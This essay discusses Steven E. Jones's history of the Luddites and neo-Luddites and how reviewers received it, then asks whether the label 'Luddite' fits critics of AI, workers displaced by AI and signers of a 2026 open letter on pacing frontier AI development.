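# Steven E. Jones's "Against Technology": its reception and its bearing on criticism of AI

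## What did Jones argue about the Luddites and the neo-Luddites?

Steven E. Jones's *Against Technology* (2006) is a cultural history of the name "Luddite". English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s called themselves Luddites, after an invented leader, Ned Ludd. People now usually use the word to mock someone who fears technology or stands in the way of progress. In the 1990s, however, some writers and activists proudly declared themselves neo-Luddites, opponents of technology in general and heirs of the workers. Jones asks how the name passed from the workers to the neo-Luddites. He thinks much of what the neo-Luddites admired in the workers came from poets, novelists and film-makers in the years between.

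Jones is a scholar of Romantic literature, the English writing of about 1789 to 1832. According to his University of South Florida faculty page, *Steven Jones*, he taught at Loyola University Chicago for 28 years and held a chair at South Florida from 2016 to 2021. He is not the physicist of the same name. *Against Technology* is a reception history, a study of how later people read, retold and reused an event, and it covers only Britain and the United States. Jones tells readers early on that he is an English professor, not a historian. He points out many mistakes about the Luddites, but he mainly wants to know what people say the Luddites did and why they say it.

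### The workers and their general

The Luddites were mostly skilled men in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire. Nottinghamshire stocking-knitters attacked the wide frames that owners used to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a large sheet of cloth, often with untrained workers at lower pay. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the nap of finished cloth with huge hand shears, attacked the gig-mills and shearing frames that were taking their work. Between 1811 and 1816, bands of men with blackened faces went out at night with sledgehammers, and owners received threatening letters in the name of General Ludd. Ned Ludd almost certainly never existed. An 1813 pamphlet traced the name to a dim, bad-tempered stocking-weaver who had once smashed his own frame, after which weavers who lost patience would say they had a good mind to "Ned Ludd it". According to the teaching site EDSITEment,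 the British government criminalised machine-breaking in 1721 and made it a capital offence in 1812. Soldiers occupied the districts, and the courts had some of the men hanged.

Jones calls the Luddites technologists because they worked complicated machines all day. They did not have to oppose machinery itself to defend their trade, which meant their wages, the quality of the cloth, and their standing as the people who knew how to make it.

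### From a labour movement to a philosophy

The Luddites themselves began the mythmaking. Jones uses "myth" to mean a story that a group tells about itself or others and that shapes what people do, whether or not it is true. The singers of the Luddites' best-known ballad told listeners to stop singing about Robin Hood, since General Ludd was now the hero of Nottinghamshire. One letter-writer gave "Robin Hoods Cave" as the return address, and in April 1812 a crowd near Manchester marched behind a straw effigy of the General. In the ballad, the stocking frames are also tried and condemned to death "By unanimous vote of the Trade". Jones reads this trial as a threatening joke and connects it to the mock trials and mock kings of workers' festivals, whereas novelists and some historians have taken it for a solemn imitation of the courts. The invented general at least unnerved the authorities,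 because he seemed to command men in several counties at once.

The Luddites kept their secrets, and most of the surviving record comes from newspapers, spies, magistrates and trials. This left room for other people's stories about them. Jones is fairly open about how thin the evidence gets. He would like to believe that the men who attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire chose their meeting place for its link with Robin Hood's death, but he admits that there is no documentary evidence for it.

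Modern writers on the Luddites often quote the Romantic poet William Blake's "dark Satanic Mills" as if he were speaking for the workers. The line dates from 1804, about seven years before the first raids, and Jones thinks the mills may stand for the forges of the war against France as much as for factories. Blake was not a nature-lover either; he lived in London nearly all his life and distrusted raw nature. His fellow Romantic William Wordsworth did love nature, but he also wrote a sonnet in which Nature embraces steamboats and railways as her lawful offspring.

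Lord Byron was the only famous poet of the period who wrote directly about the Luddites. His first speech in the House of Lords, on 27 February 1812, opposed the bill to hang frame-breakers. In a letter beforehand, he joked that a fellow peer might think him "half a frame-breaker". Jones does not doubt Byron's sympathy, but notes that he was also borrowing the men's glamour, weeks before a poem about a brooding wanderer made him a celebrity. In turn, the Luddites came to look more like Byron, as passionate outlaws who each had a private grievance against the world, and a movement that had depended on anonymity acquired individual heroes.

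*Frankenstein*, which Mary Shelley began in 1816 and published in 1818, has no Luddites in it. Jones points out that to call it a Luddite novel, a reader has to accept that Victor Frankenstein represents an industrialist or technologist, that his creature represents machinery, and that the creature's revenge represents the Luddites' revenge *on* machinery. But the creature can hardly be both the machine and the machine-breaker. Shelley's circle was also keen on science. Her husband Percy turned his Oxford rooms into a chemistry laboratory and later invested in a steamboat. In her 1848 novel *Mary Barton*, Elizabeth Gaskell used the monster as an image of the factory workers. The idea of the monster as runaway technology came largely from later readers, with help from stage and film versions. It is now so familiar that Greenpeace can put "Frankenfood" on a parody cereal box and expect everyone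 to understand.

Jones gives another chapter to fiction about the Luddites, from Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley* through forgotten Victorian novels to a "steampunk" fantasy. He groups Frank Peel's local history with these works, and even E. P. Thompson's social history, the source of much modern sympathy for the Luddites, because he thinks Thompson owed something to the novelists. Jones traces modern neo-Luddism to the 1960s counterculture, which was closely divided between hope for a benign technology and dread of an apocalyptic one, though often the same people felt both. He treats Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" as pivotal. The decade produced a popular attitude that people could hold without belonging to a trade or any organisation.

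### The argument with Kirkpatrick Sale

Some neo-Luddites of the 1990s wrote against computers and the supposed death of the book, while others fought genetically modified crops or global trade. Their central text was *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) by Kirkpatrick Sale, who opened public readings by smashing a computer with a sledgehammer. In April 1996 Sale addressed a "Second Luddite Congress" in Ohio, though Jones remarks that the first congress was a convenient fiction.

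Jones thinks the case for a single continuous philosophy rests mostly on the arrangement of Sale's book, which has one part on the Luddites and one on the neo-Luddites. He objects first to the title, "Rebels Against the Future", because it makes the Luddites into Romantic individuals looking beyond their own time, when they were fighting over particular changes then under way in their trade. They could not have foreseen our present, which is the future they are supposed to have rejected. Jones also objects to Sale's picture of people mourning a ruined natural paradise. Some Luddites opposed laissez-faire economics and some wanted political reform, but he finds no evidence that they were environmentalists. He says they wanted a more civilised life and a more prosperous trade.

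Jones is also bothered by the social distance between the Luddites and the neo-Luddites. At a conference in New York in 2001, Sale parodied the end of the *Communist Manifesto*, where Marx tells workers they have nothing to lose but their chains. Sale was asking professionals to give up their computers, and he told them they had nothing to lose but the boxes on their desks.

Jones does concede one "demonstrable historical connection" between the Luddites and anti-globalisation protesters, because some Luddites also saw a larger economic system behind the machines and fought the doctrine of free trade that went with it. He also grants that Sale had a precedent for reviving Ned Ludd to bring ecologists, anarchists and critics of computers under one banner. In Nottinghamshire, Ludd grew out of the existing culture of the trade, but around Manchester the name came from elsewhere and was useful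 for uniting weavers, spinners, colliers and political radicals who had different grievances. In a review, McKusick (2007) credited Jones with showing continuities as well as differences.

### Four contrasts

Jones scatters the differences through several chapters and never sets them out as a table. They come down to these:

1. **Collective or individual action.** The Luddites acted together, anonymously, with the cover of their neighbours. Neo-Luddism is typically a personal conviction or a way of living, such as doing without a television or a mobile phone.
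2. **Particular machines or "technology" in the abstract.** The Luddites broke certain frames belonging to certain owners and had no modern concept of technology. Neo-Luddites oppose a single force that they find everywhere.
3. **Producers or consumers.** Jones borrows this from the writer Edward Tenner, who contrasted "the indignation of nineteenth century producers" with the irritation of late twentieth-century consumers.
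4. **Economic justice or a spiritual and ecological choice.** The Luddites wanted fair wages and control over their trade. Neo-Luddites more often want a simpler life, an unspoiled nature or a self that machines have not diminished.

These are tendencies, and Jones's own examples do not fit them neatly. In 1998 a group calling itself the California Croppers destroyed a plot of genetically engineered corn near Berkeley by playing football on it. This was a collective act against a particular technology, but the group's members were not farm labourers and made no wage demands. Jones also describes the antinuclear coalition of the 1980s, which resisted one specific technology, as "arguably a neo-Luddite movement".

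The first contrast fits poorly with a founding document of the neo-Luddite movement, Chellis Glendinning's *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990). Glendinning called the personal view of technology "dangerously limited" and wanted critics to ask what a technology destroys and who bears the loss, which is close to a Luddite question. She does fit Jones's second contrast. As Sale quotes her in *The Neo-Luddites*, banning individual things like pesticides would not be enough; resistance needed "the creation of a new worldview". A group can therefore resemble the workers of 1811 in one respect and the neo-Luddites of the 1990s in another, so it seems better to apply the four contrasts separately than to ask whether somebody is a "real" Luddite.

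Jones also rejects the contrast between Luddites who acted and neo-Luddites who merely make gestures. The Luddites used symbolism too, even while breaking machines. The sledgehammers used on Yorkshire frames came from the workshop of Enoch Taylor, who also made much of the machinery, and the men had a saying: "Enoch made them, Enoch shall smash them."

### The mirror of the boom

Jones thinks it makes sense that a movement against technology flourished during the 1990s internet boom. Investors were buying the idea of technology as an autonomous force, one that moves in its own direction whatever people decide, as much as they were buying any product. Neo-Luddites held the same idea but saw the force as bad rather than good. Jones calls their movement the boom's "negatively inflected mirror image" and suggests that if it had not existed, the technophiles would have had to invent it.

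Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, took the optimistic side when he wrote in 1995, "No one gets to vote on whether technology is going to change our lives." A convinced neo-Luddite could have written the same sentence in despair. Together, the two positions reduce the choice to welcoming technology or renouncing it, and leave out questions about particular machines and who should own them.

Jones rejects the premise that the two camps share on the grounds that technology is always a human system, with owners, programmers and participants, and so is never one thing that a person could be for or against. He agrees with the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier that treating technology as autonomous is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jones helped to build Romantic Circles, a scholarly website, and admits to a "professional investment" in a fairly positive view of information technology. He recommends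 taking hold of specific technologies and re-engineering them, which is easier for someone who can build a website than for a cropper whose employer has bought a shearing frame.

Some people inside the industry also feared an autonomous technology. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of robotics, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Joy described reading a bleak passage about humans losing their autonomy to intelligent machines, quoted in a manuscript by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and then discovering that Ted Kaczynski had written it. In Jones's reading, the essay shows that Joy feared both the machines and being taken for a Luddite.

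### Kaczynski and the monster called Technology

Jones ended the book with Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. Jones discussed him again with the historian Nathan Connolly in *The Terror of Technology*, a segment of the 22 February 2019 episode of the American history programme *BackStory*, *Man vs. the Machine*. He told Connolly that Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, epitomised the neo-Luddism of the 1990s. Kaczynski made the rejection of technology a personal, almost spiritual decision, and wrote at length about malaise and low self-esteem. He also described technology as an abstract force with a life of its own.

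Jones then showed how the abstraction can lead to murder. If technology pervades society, nobody can keep the good parts and give up the bad, so the entire system has to come down. And if everyone connected with the system serves it, almost any of them can be a target. Kaczynski's targets included academic researchers and people who worked in computer shops. The Luddites made threats and notoriously killed one mill owner, but they mostly chose their targets by what a particular employer was doing to a particular trade.

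Kaczynski does not seem typical of the neo-Luddites. He had no formal tie to the movement, and a whole section of his manifesto attacks leftists, who made up a good part of the neo-Luddite coalition that Jones describes. Most neo-Luddites Jones knew were people like his neighbour, an organic gardener who proudly called herself a Luddite and drove a computerised hybrid car. Kaczynski does show where the idea of technology as total and autonomous can lead someone who accepts all its implications.

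Jones's broader objection in the interview applies to the gardener too. He called the sense that technology is bigger than we can handle a "perfectly legitimate initial response" to what humans have unleashed since 1945. But he said that treating technology "with a capital T" as a monster places the damage outside us and makes it "no longer a human problem". His examples were the state of the environment, which people have caused and must answer for, and mass surveillance. He wanted people to ask who controls the surveillance data, to what ends, and in whose interest, and he thought that talk of an all-pervading, unstoppable technology obscured those questions.

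## How did reviewers and later writers receive the book?

Reviewers liked *Against Technology*. Three of them wrote about it in 2007, for readers in physics, Romantic literature and communication studies, and Routledge, Jones's publisher, quotes all three on its page for the book. None pressed a serious objection, but they understood Jones's argument differently. The physicist described a movement running from the Luddites to the Unabomber, while the other two described large differences between the Luddites and the people who later took their name.

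### A straight line to the Unabomber

Robert L. Park, a physics professor at the University of Maryland, reviewed the book in *Physics Today* in April 2007 and told scientists and technologists to pay close attention to it. He wrote that technologists usually answer their critics by showing that the benefits of technology outweigh the harms. He thought they were probably right, but that this argument did nothing for the anxieties of a mostly nontechnical public. He found Jones's approach, which draws on poems, novels and films, much more interesting.

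Yet Park also wrote that Jones "traces the movement" from the Luddites to Ted Kaczynski. Jones disputes that continuity and traces a name and the stories attached to it. Park may have used "movement" loosely, since he did notice that neo-Luddites usually have ideological motives and seldom worry only about their jobs, but the rest of his review makes that reading harder to accept. He opened with "There is a little Ned Ludd in us all", and explained this by our evolution as hunter-gatherers in a wilderness. This turns a dispute over wages and cheap stockings into a feeling that anyone might have about technology. He also put the workers in Blake's "dark Satanic mills", a habit of quotation that Jones tries to correct.

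Park also wrote, incorrectly, that Jones begins with the Romantic poets, who are the subject of the third chapter. The first chapter covers the neo-Luddites of the 1990s and the internet boom, and Jones then goes back to the movement's supposed ancestors. Park's mistake is understandable, because the subtitle, "From the Luddites to Neo-Luddism", suggests a chronological account.

Much of the review is about Park's own concerns. He complained that NASA wanted to replace its Mars rovers with astronauts, and he blamed religion for leading the opposition to technology. He ended by warning against a retreat to a simpler time, which population growth had made impossible anyway. That leaves readers choosing between progress and retreat, a choice Jones thinks they should refuse. Routledge's extract from the review includes the warning, though it is Park's opinion, not a description of the book.

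### The gulf

James C. McKusick, a scholar of Romanticism at the University of Montana, called the book "magisterial" in *The Wordsworth Circle*, a journal in his and Jones's field. He started from Jones's statement that his subject was the "history of the idea of the Luddites". McKusick said that leading neo-Luddites had borrowed the Luddites' name for their own purposes, generally without acknowledging the "vast historical gulf" between themselves and the working-class radicals of the 1810s.

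McKusick also gave a good short account of how the gulf opened. The Luddites had fought over particular machines. Victorian writers used the memory of the Luddites to ask a more abstract question, whether people were the masters or the servants of "the Machine". In the twentieth century this became a fear that robots would replace human beings altogether. McKusick illustrates the resulting distance with Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley* (1849), in which two middle-class women watch a night attack on a mill from far off and can barely tell what is happening. Jones compares them to modern readers, who are also "peering backward into the darkness of the limited archival record".

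The praise came from a journal Jones had written for three years earlier, when he reviewed a collection of the Luddites' letters and other texts (*The Writings of the Luddites by Kevin Binfield*, 2004). McKusick recommended the book to readers of British Romantic literature and did not ask whether Jones had been fair to the neo-Luddites. He was also less careful than Jones about who they were, listing hippies, Earth First activists, computer hackers, revellers at the Burning Man festival and even Kaczynski as "self-declared" modern Luddites.

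D. Travers Scott, of the University of Southern California, reviewed *Against Technology* with two other Routledge titles in the *International Journal of Communication*. Scott (2007) found the book accessible and well informed, and gave the most exact summary of its comparison between the Luddites and the neo-Luddites. In his account, the two groups share radical anticapitalism and a skill with publicity, but differ in their economic circumstances, class, philosophy, actions, and whom or what they see as the enemy.

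Most of the list is accurate. The Luddites' threatening letters and songs were good publicity. "Radical anticapitalism" seems too strong, though, since a cropper who wanted decent wages in a prosperous trade was not necessarily against capitalism. The last item matters most, because someone who thinks the enemy is an employer with a new frame will act differently from someone who thinks it is technology.

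Scott directed his objections at one of the other books, *The Human Factor* by the engineering professor Kim Vicente. Vicente wanted engineers to design machines and workplaces around people, which is not a neo-Luddite aim. But he argued for it by describing technology as a force that had escaped human control and threatened humanity's future, while also calling cultural progress inevitable. Scott thought the two claims contradicted each other and that the alarm undermined a sensible case for better design. He grouped Jones with Brian Winston, whose history of media and free expression, *Messages*, attacks exaggerated claims that new media bring revolutions. Jones similarly challenged technology's enemies by showing how people had built up the myth of a demonic technology over two centuries.

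Vicente is useful evidence for Jones because he wrote as an engineer in favour of better engineering, yet talked about technology much as the neo-Luddites did. Scott did not use him that way. Jones had argued that the industry's enthusiasts and its enemies shared the idea of an autonomous technology, but none of the three reviewers discussed that argument or the internet boom that prompted it. They also did not mention Kirkpatrick Sale, whose account of the Luddites Jones had worked hard to refute.

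### Two threads, three years earlier

A reviewer for American Scientist (2003) separated the two traditions before Jones did, while discussing *Against the Machine* by Nicols Fox. Fox's sympathetic history presented the Luddites, the Romantic poets, conservationists and back-to-the-land settlers as part of one long resistance to the machine, but the reviewer saw "at least two threads". One was resistance to mechanised work by people who feared poverty or a life of mindless repetition. The other was a moral or aesthetic dislike of machines, which went back to pastoral poetry and was far older than the factories.

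The reviewer reached this conclusion by comparing the machines that Fox and the Luddites opposed. The Luddites attacked equipment that owners used to produce wealth, and wanted to change the terms of their employment. Fox was mostly annoyed by televisions, refrigerators, microwave ovens and telephones. The reviewer called this "consumer-goods Luddism" and noted, as Jones later would, that the weavers and knitters left no record of wanting to defend the wilderness.

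The review also gives a good example of the limits of personal withdrawal. Fox admired Nan and Arthur Kellam, who lived for 40 years without electricity on a small island off Maine. Judging by the rubbish Fox inspected, they lived on peanuts and sardines. The reviewer had no objection to the Kellams but pointed out that other people had to keep tinning the sardines. Withdrawal also does little about technologies that whole societies have to decide on, such as nuclear power.

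The distinction between the two threads was available before 2006, and Jones borrowed part of it from Edward Tenner. Jones added an explanation of how people came to mistake the two for one. Fox's evidence for a single tradition came largely from literature and art. Jones examined much of the same literature but treated the tradition as something its writers had made up.

### What critics could say

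The nearest thing to criticism from a historian of technology seems to be a passing remark by Zachary Loeb, then a doctoral student in the history and sociology of science at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Specters of Ludd*, an essay on Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), Loeb sorted books about the Luddites into several camps. One camp was books that "draw lines (good or bad)" from the Luddites to later activists, and he gave Sale as an approving example and Jones as a disapproving one.

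This is half right. Jones disapproves of much of neo-Luddism, but he does not object to the Luddites, and his main complaint about Sale is that Sale connected the two at all. Grouping them together repeats Park's reading with the sympathies reversed.

Loeb was more sympathetic to the neo-Luddites than Jones was. He asked readers to remember that Chellis Glendinning wrote her manifesto in 1990, before most people had a computer. He also recalled her first principle, "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology," which counts against defining neo-Luddism as opposition to technology in general. Jones could reply that the same manifesto called for dismantling whole classes of technology, including computers and genetic engineering, and Loeb conceded that such a demand can look like indiscriminate smashing. But Glendinning also wanted people to search for new kinds of technology, so her opposition was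 less complete than the label suggests.

A stronger objection can be drawn from Loeb's summary of Mueller, though Loeb did not apply it to Jones. Workers went on fighting machines long after 1816. Farm labourers broke machinery in the Swing Riots, workers at the Watertown Arsenal struck against "scientific management" in the early twentieth century, and miners, factory hands and dockers held unofficial strikes against automation after the Second World War. Most of these people did not use Ned Ludd's name. Jones follows the name, so his chapters go from the Luddites to poets, novelists, hippies and the neo-Luddites, and none is about later industrial disputes. This choice makes the break look as wide as possible, because it compares ruined croppers with professionals who are tired of their computers rather than with dockers, with whom the croppers would have had more in common.

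Jones can fairly answer that he was writing the history of an idea, and that strikers who never called themselves Luddites did little to shape what the word means now. That answer also limits what he can claim. He gives good reasons to think that the neo-Luddites were poor successors to the workers of 1811, but does not show that those workers had no better successors.

### Who has used it since

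The book's influence is easy to overestimate because many people now make a point that Jones made. In *Decelerate Now*, an essay adapted from his book, Mueller (2020) wrote that the Luddites were skilled users of technology and did not oppose all of it. Jones had called them technologists. But labour historians had long explained machine-breaking as a tactic in disputes over pay, and the *American Scientist* reviewer was already repeating their view in 2003. Mueller could have got the point from any of them, and Loeb, not Mueller, set the two in debate. Two later books, Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* and Jathan Sadowski's *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, also defend the Luddites, but their agreement with Jones on this point is no evidence that Merchant or Sadowski drew on him.

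*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, also partly resembles Jones's argument. It compares the artists to the Luddites, "not as anti-technology reactionaries, but as workers" who saw that the future on offer was not meant for them. Jones could have made the point that the Luddites were not reactionaries, but the point about the future is closer to Sale's "rebels against the future", a description that Jones rejected.

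Few writers on AI seem to have made clear use of the book. One who did is Jane Adams, an artist at Northeastern University's computing college who spent almost two years making pictures with image-generating models. In *One Artist's Personal Reflections on Methods and Ethics of Creating Mixed Media*, Adams (2022) cited Jones to distinguish the Luddites, whom she described as organised labourers protesting an economic injustice, from neo-Luddism, a "romantic ideal of simple living". She then asked readers to make similar distinctions among the detractors of any new technology. She had just compared people who say that AI pictures are "not art" with people who said the same of photographs in the 1850s. Jones's distinction qualifies that comparison, because some critics of AI art might have a grievance about work and money that the history of photography would not answer.

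Adams's examples show how the critics might be sorted, though she did not sort them herself. In one, an artists' collective sold an AI-generated portrait at Christie's for $432,500, and Adams thought the developer who had trained the model should have been paid. He received nothing. In the other, a picture credited to a humanoid robot called Sophia sold for nearly $700,000, and Adams objected that the publicity hid the people who had built the robot and selected its art. She joked that her reluctance to call a robot an artist might make her a neo-Luddite. That stretches Jones's term, since a person can believe that only humans make art without wanting a simpler life or fearing technology as a whole. Her complaint about the hidden workers is closer to the Luddites' side of Jones's distinction.

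For Work / Against Work, an online bibliography of debates about work, lists the book under Luddism and automation, which shows only that a compiler thought it relevant. Jones may have reached more classrooms through his interview on the podcast *BackStory* than through the book. A lesson on the teaching site EDSITEment asks students why he thinks it is dangerous to treat technology as "a force outside of humanity", and why it matters who controls data and whose interests its use serves. Both questions come from the interview, and the lesson does not cite the book.

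Jones gave that interview in February 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. He has made no known statement about generative AI. Adams applied his distinction to AI herself, and anyone who extends it further would also be making their own argument.

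## Does the label "Luddite" fit critics of AI and people who warn of AI risk?

People were calling those who warned about AI "Luddites" long before chatbots existed. They may mean that someone fears technology, is wrong about jobs, or is holding up progress, and the evidence for each charge differs a good deal. Some critics of AI may also resemble the historical Luddites, though not in the way that the people mocking them intend.

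### From Bill Joy to David Friedberg

In an April 2000 *Wired* essay, Bill Joy warned that new technologies could make humans an endangered species, and he wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Jones thought Joy was afraid of being taken for a Luddite when he published it, and some critics did call his position neo-Luddism or obscurantism. Others addressed his argument. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused him of tunnel vision for ignoring the social factors that shape what a technology does. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued that a ban on research towards human-level AI would fail, since researchers could easily hide the work and governments could hardly verify that anyone had stopped.

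The clearest example of the label being applied to people who warn of AI risk comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that gave an annual "Luddite Award" for the year's worst obstruction of innovation. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees, the first of which was "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. On 19 January 2016, ITIF (2016) announced that the "alarmists" had won the public online vote with 27 percent.

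ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, justified the name by saying that Ned Ludd had wanted to smash mechanised looms and halt industrial progress. But the workers who used Ludd's name were defending a trade. ITIF applied the label much more widely, to nominees that included states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", and governments that had favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing passengers. The taxi drivers did have a trade to defend, but the limits on plate readers concerned surveillance data, which is one of the subjects Jones wanted people to argue about.

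Musk was an odd choice for ITIF's Luddite award. VentureBeat's *Tech policy group brands Elon Musk a Luddite* pointed out that he had just joined other technology leaders in creating OpenAI. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the whole exercise "dumb" and recalled that the previous year's award had gone to state governments that stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers. Atkinson himself said that "of course" neither Musk nor Hawking, who were both given the award, was personally a Luddite, but he accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to a "neo-Luddite impulse" in society.

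In June 2026 the technology investor David Friedberg, an adviser to the White House, called the expectation that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day" on the business podcast *All-In*. NPR's *Get with the times* quoted the remark in a piece on the history of the word "Luddite". The journalist Brian Merchant told NPR that prosecutors had presented the original Luddites as backward-looking from the start, and that business interests soon found the description useful.

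Opponents of AI-risk advocates now seem to prefer other names to "Luddite". In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) described this as an alleged $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. "Doomer" implies that someone is gloomy and, in Sacks's version, well funded, while "Luddite" suggests someone who cannot keep up.

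### Fear, jobs and progress

The charge of fearing technology is the weakest. A May 2023 essay in The Conversation argued that people like Musk and Bill Gates rejected the belief that every technological advance is good for society, but did not reject technology or innovation. This seems right, although some AI-risk advocates are plainly frightened. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, says that if experts disagreed as badly about whether a bridge would collapse as they do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. Someone may think Soares has the odds wrong, but his argument is about one technology and does not require a fear of technology in general.

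People who expect AI to take jobs may not fear it in the relevant sense either. Someone who thinks AI will soon replace accountants has a higher opinion of its abilities than someone who thinks it can't do arithmetic.

Friedberg's charge that they are wrong about jobs is much better supported. Economists sometimes use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving machines must cause lasting mass unemployment. Steam, electricity and computers all raised this fear, but labour markets adjusted as new work appeared, and no prediction of permanent mass unemployment made since 1811 has yet come true. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could again create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

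It is too early to call the fear about AI disproven, though. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, mostly because employers had not hired people in the first place. The researchers warned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree might explain part of the gap (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among the graduates most exposed to AI.

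Other researchers find that AI has hurt pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations for the investment firm Apollo, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They detected no effect on employment, but after 2023 real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent in the occupations where people used AI most, and the lowest earners lost the most. They suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages rather than cutting staff.

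This matters for the label "Luddite" because the Luddites were complaining about their own pay and trades, not forecasting national unemployment. Later growth in total employment did not make the croppers wrong about their own trade. If Edlich and Slok are right, the prediction that AI will destroy jobs may be mistaken, while the Luddites' complaint that owners use machines to pay people less holds up fairly well.

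Even the optimistic forecast is consistent with that complaint. Ramírez and colleagues expect about 11 million Americans to need new occupations, and think only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining. Most of the declining employment is in the worse-paid occupations. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. The historical argument assumes that people will find other work that machines do less well. That assumption may be less safe for AI than it was for the loom, since AI also does office work and some of the new tasks that might have replaced that work.

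The remaining charge is that these critics obstruct progress. In 2016 Atkinson feared that talk of catastrophe would scare off the investors and governments whose money AI needed. That doesn't seem to have happened. Musk helped found OpenAI while worrying about AI, and ten years later the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research.

But some AI-risk advocates do want to be able to slow AI down, and a slowdown can do harm. If AI would have found a cure in 2030 and finds it in 2032 instead, people will die in between. Atkinson's worry about growth and wages is also reasonable. Anyone who dismisses these advocates as Luddites, however, assumes that any delay is a loss without considering what the extra time might achieve.

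### Enoch Taylor's side of the business

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, is the best test of whether AI-risk advocates are Luddites in any historical sense. Everyone who signed it worked for a leading AI company. The signers wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", while competition stopped any one company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

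In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signers the next day and reprinted a tally that put them at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Most employees had not signed, but many of their bosses had, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Geoff Penington of OpenAI commented that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

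Jones's four contrasts between the Luddites and the neo-Luddites give a mixed result for the letter's signers. Like the Luddites, they acted collectively, but unlike the Luddites, most signed their own names and none risked being hanged for it. One OpenAI employee is listed under his online pseudonym, "roon", though he says he signed with his real name and the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

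The signers' target is also specific. They single out automated AI development at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems, and say in their first sentence that AI could make the future dramatically better. This is not opposition to technology in general. But unlike the Luddites, who broke frames already in workshops, the signers are mainly worried about systems that do not exist yet. Kirkpatrick Sale's title, *Rebels Against the Future*, which Jones thought wrong for the Luddites, would better describe AI-risk advocates, at least those who want to stop the technology altogether.

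Employees of AI companies who warn of AI risk are producers, as the Luddites were, but they produce the technology they warn about. Their nearest counterpart in Yorkshire in 1812 is Enoch Taylor, who made both the shearing frames and the hammers that Luddites used to break them. A cropper could lose his living to the frame, whereas some of these employees would presumably lose money if AI development slowed. Guggenheim describes many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires or "decamillionaires".

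People who warn of AI risk fit neither side of Jones's contrast between economic justice and a spiritual or ecological choice. They want people to stay in control of a dangerous technology, not better wages or a simpler life. The antinuclear coalition of the 1980s, which Jones called "arguably" neo-Luddite, is a closer match, and so are the atomic scientists whom Joy held up as a warning in 2000. Workers who object to how employers use AI have a much better claim to the Luddites as ancestors.

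People who warn of AI risk also disagree about how far to go. Soares thought the letter was "softpedaling", and Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Another signer at OpenAI promised to fight a permanent pause. Calling them all Luddites or all moderates hides this disagreement.

### Does AI have a will of its own?

Jones also objected that the neo-Luddites treated technology as a single autonomous force. Part of the letter is open to the same objection, because capabilities accelerating out of control can sound like something no one is causing. But the signers blame competition between companies and countries, which is a human cause, and they want people to have a choice about it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes, which is close to the opposite of Gates's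 remark in 1995 that nobody gets to vote on technology.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni, who works on the environmental costs of AI, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, raise an objection to AI's opponents much like Jones's. They argue that "AI" can refer to a method, a particular model, an application, an industry or an imagined superintelligence, and that people switch between these meanings without noticing. They cite graffiti in Montréal that reads "on smash l'IA icitte", or "we smash AI here". It is less clear what smashing AI would involve than it was for the Luddite croppers, who smashed particular frames.

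Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protesters who attack "AI" as one thing help create the impression that it is one thing, an agent with its own tendencies. In their view, this suits the companies, because a product that might destroy civilisation seems powerful and therefore valuable. When people discuss whether it will escape, fewer ask about the electricity, the workers or whose data the companies took. Luccioni and LaCroix call this an inverted moral panic because the industry's own leaders spread the alarm about their product, whereas in the usual kind respectable people panic about a group of outsiders.

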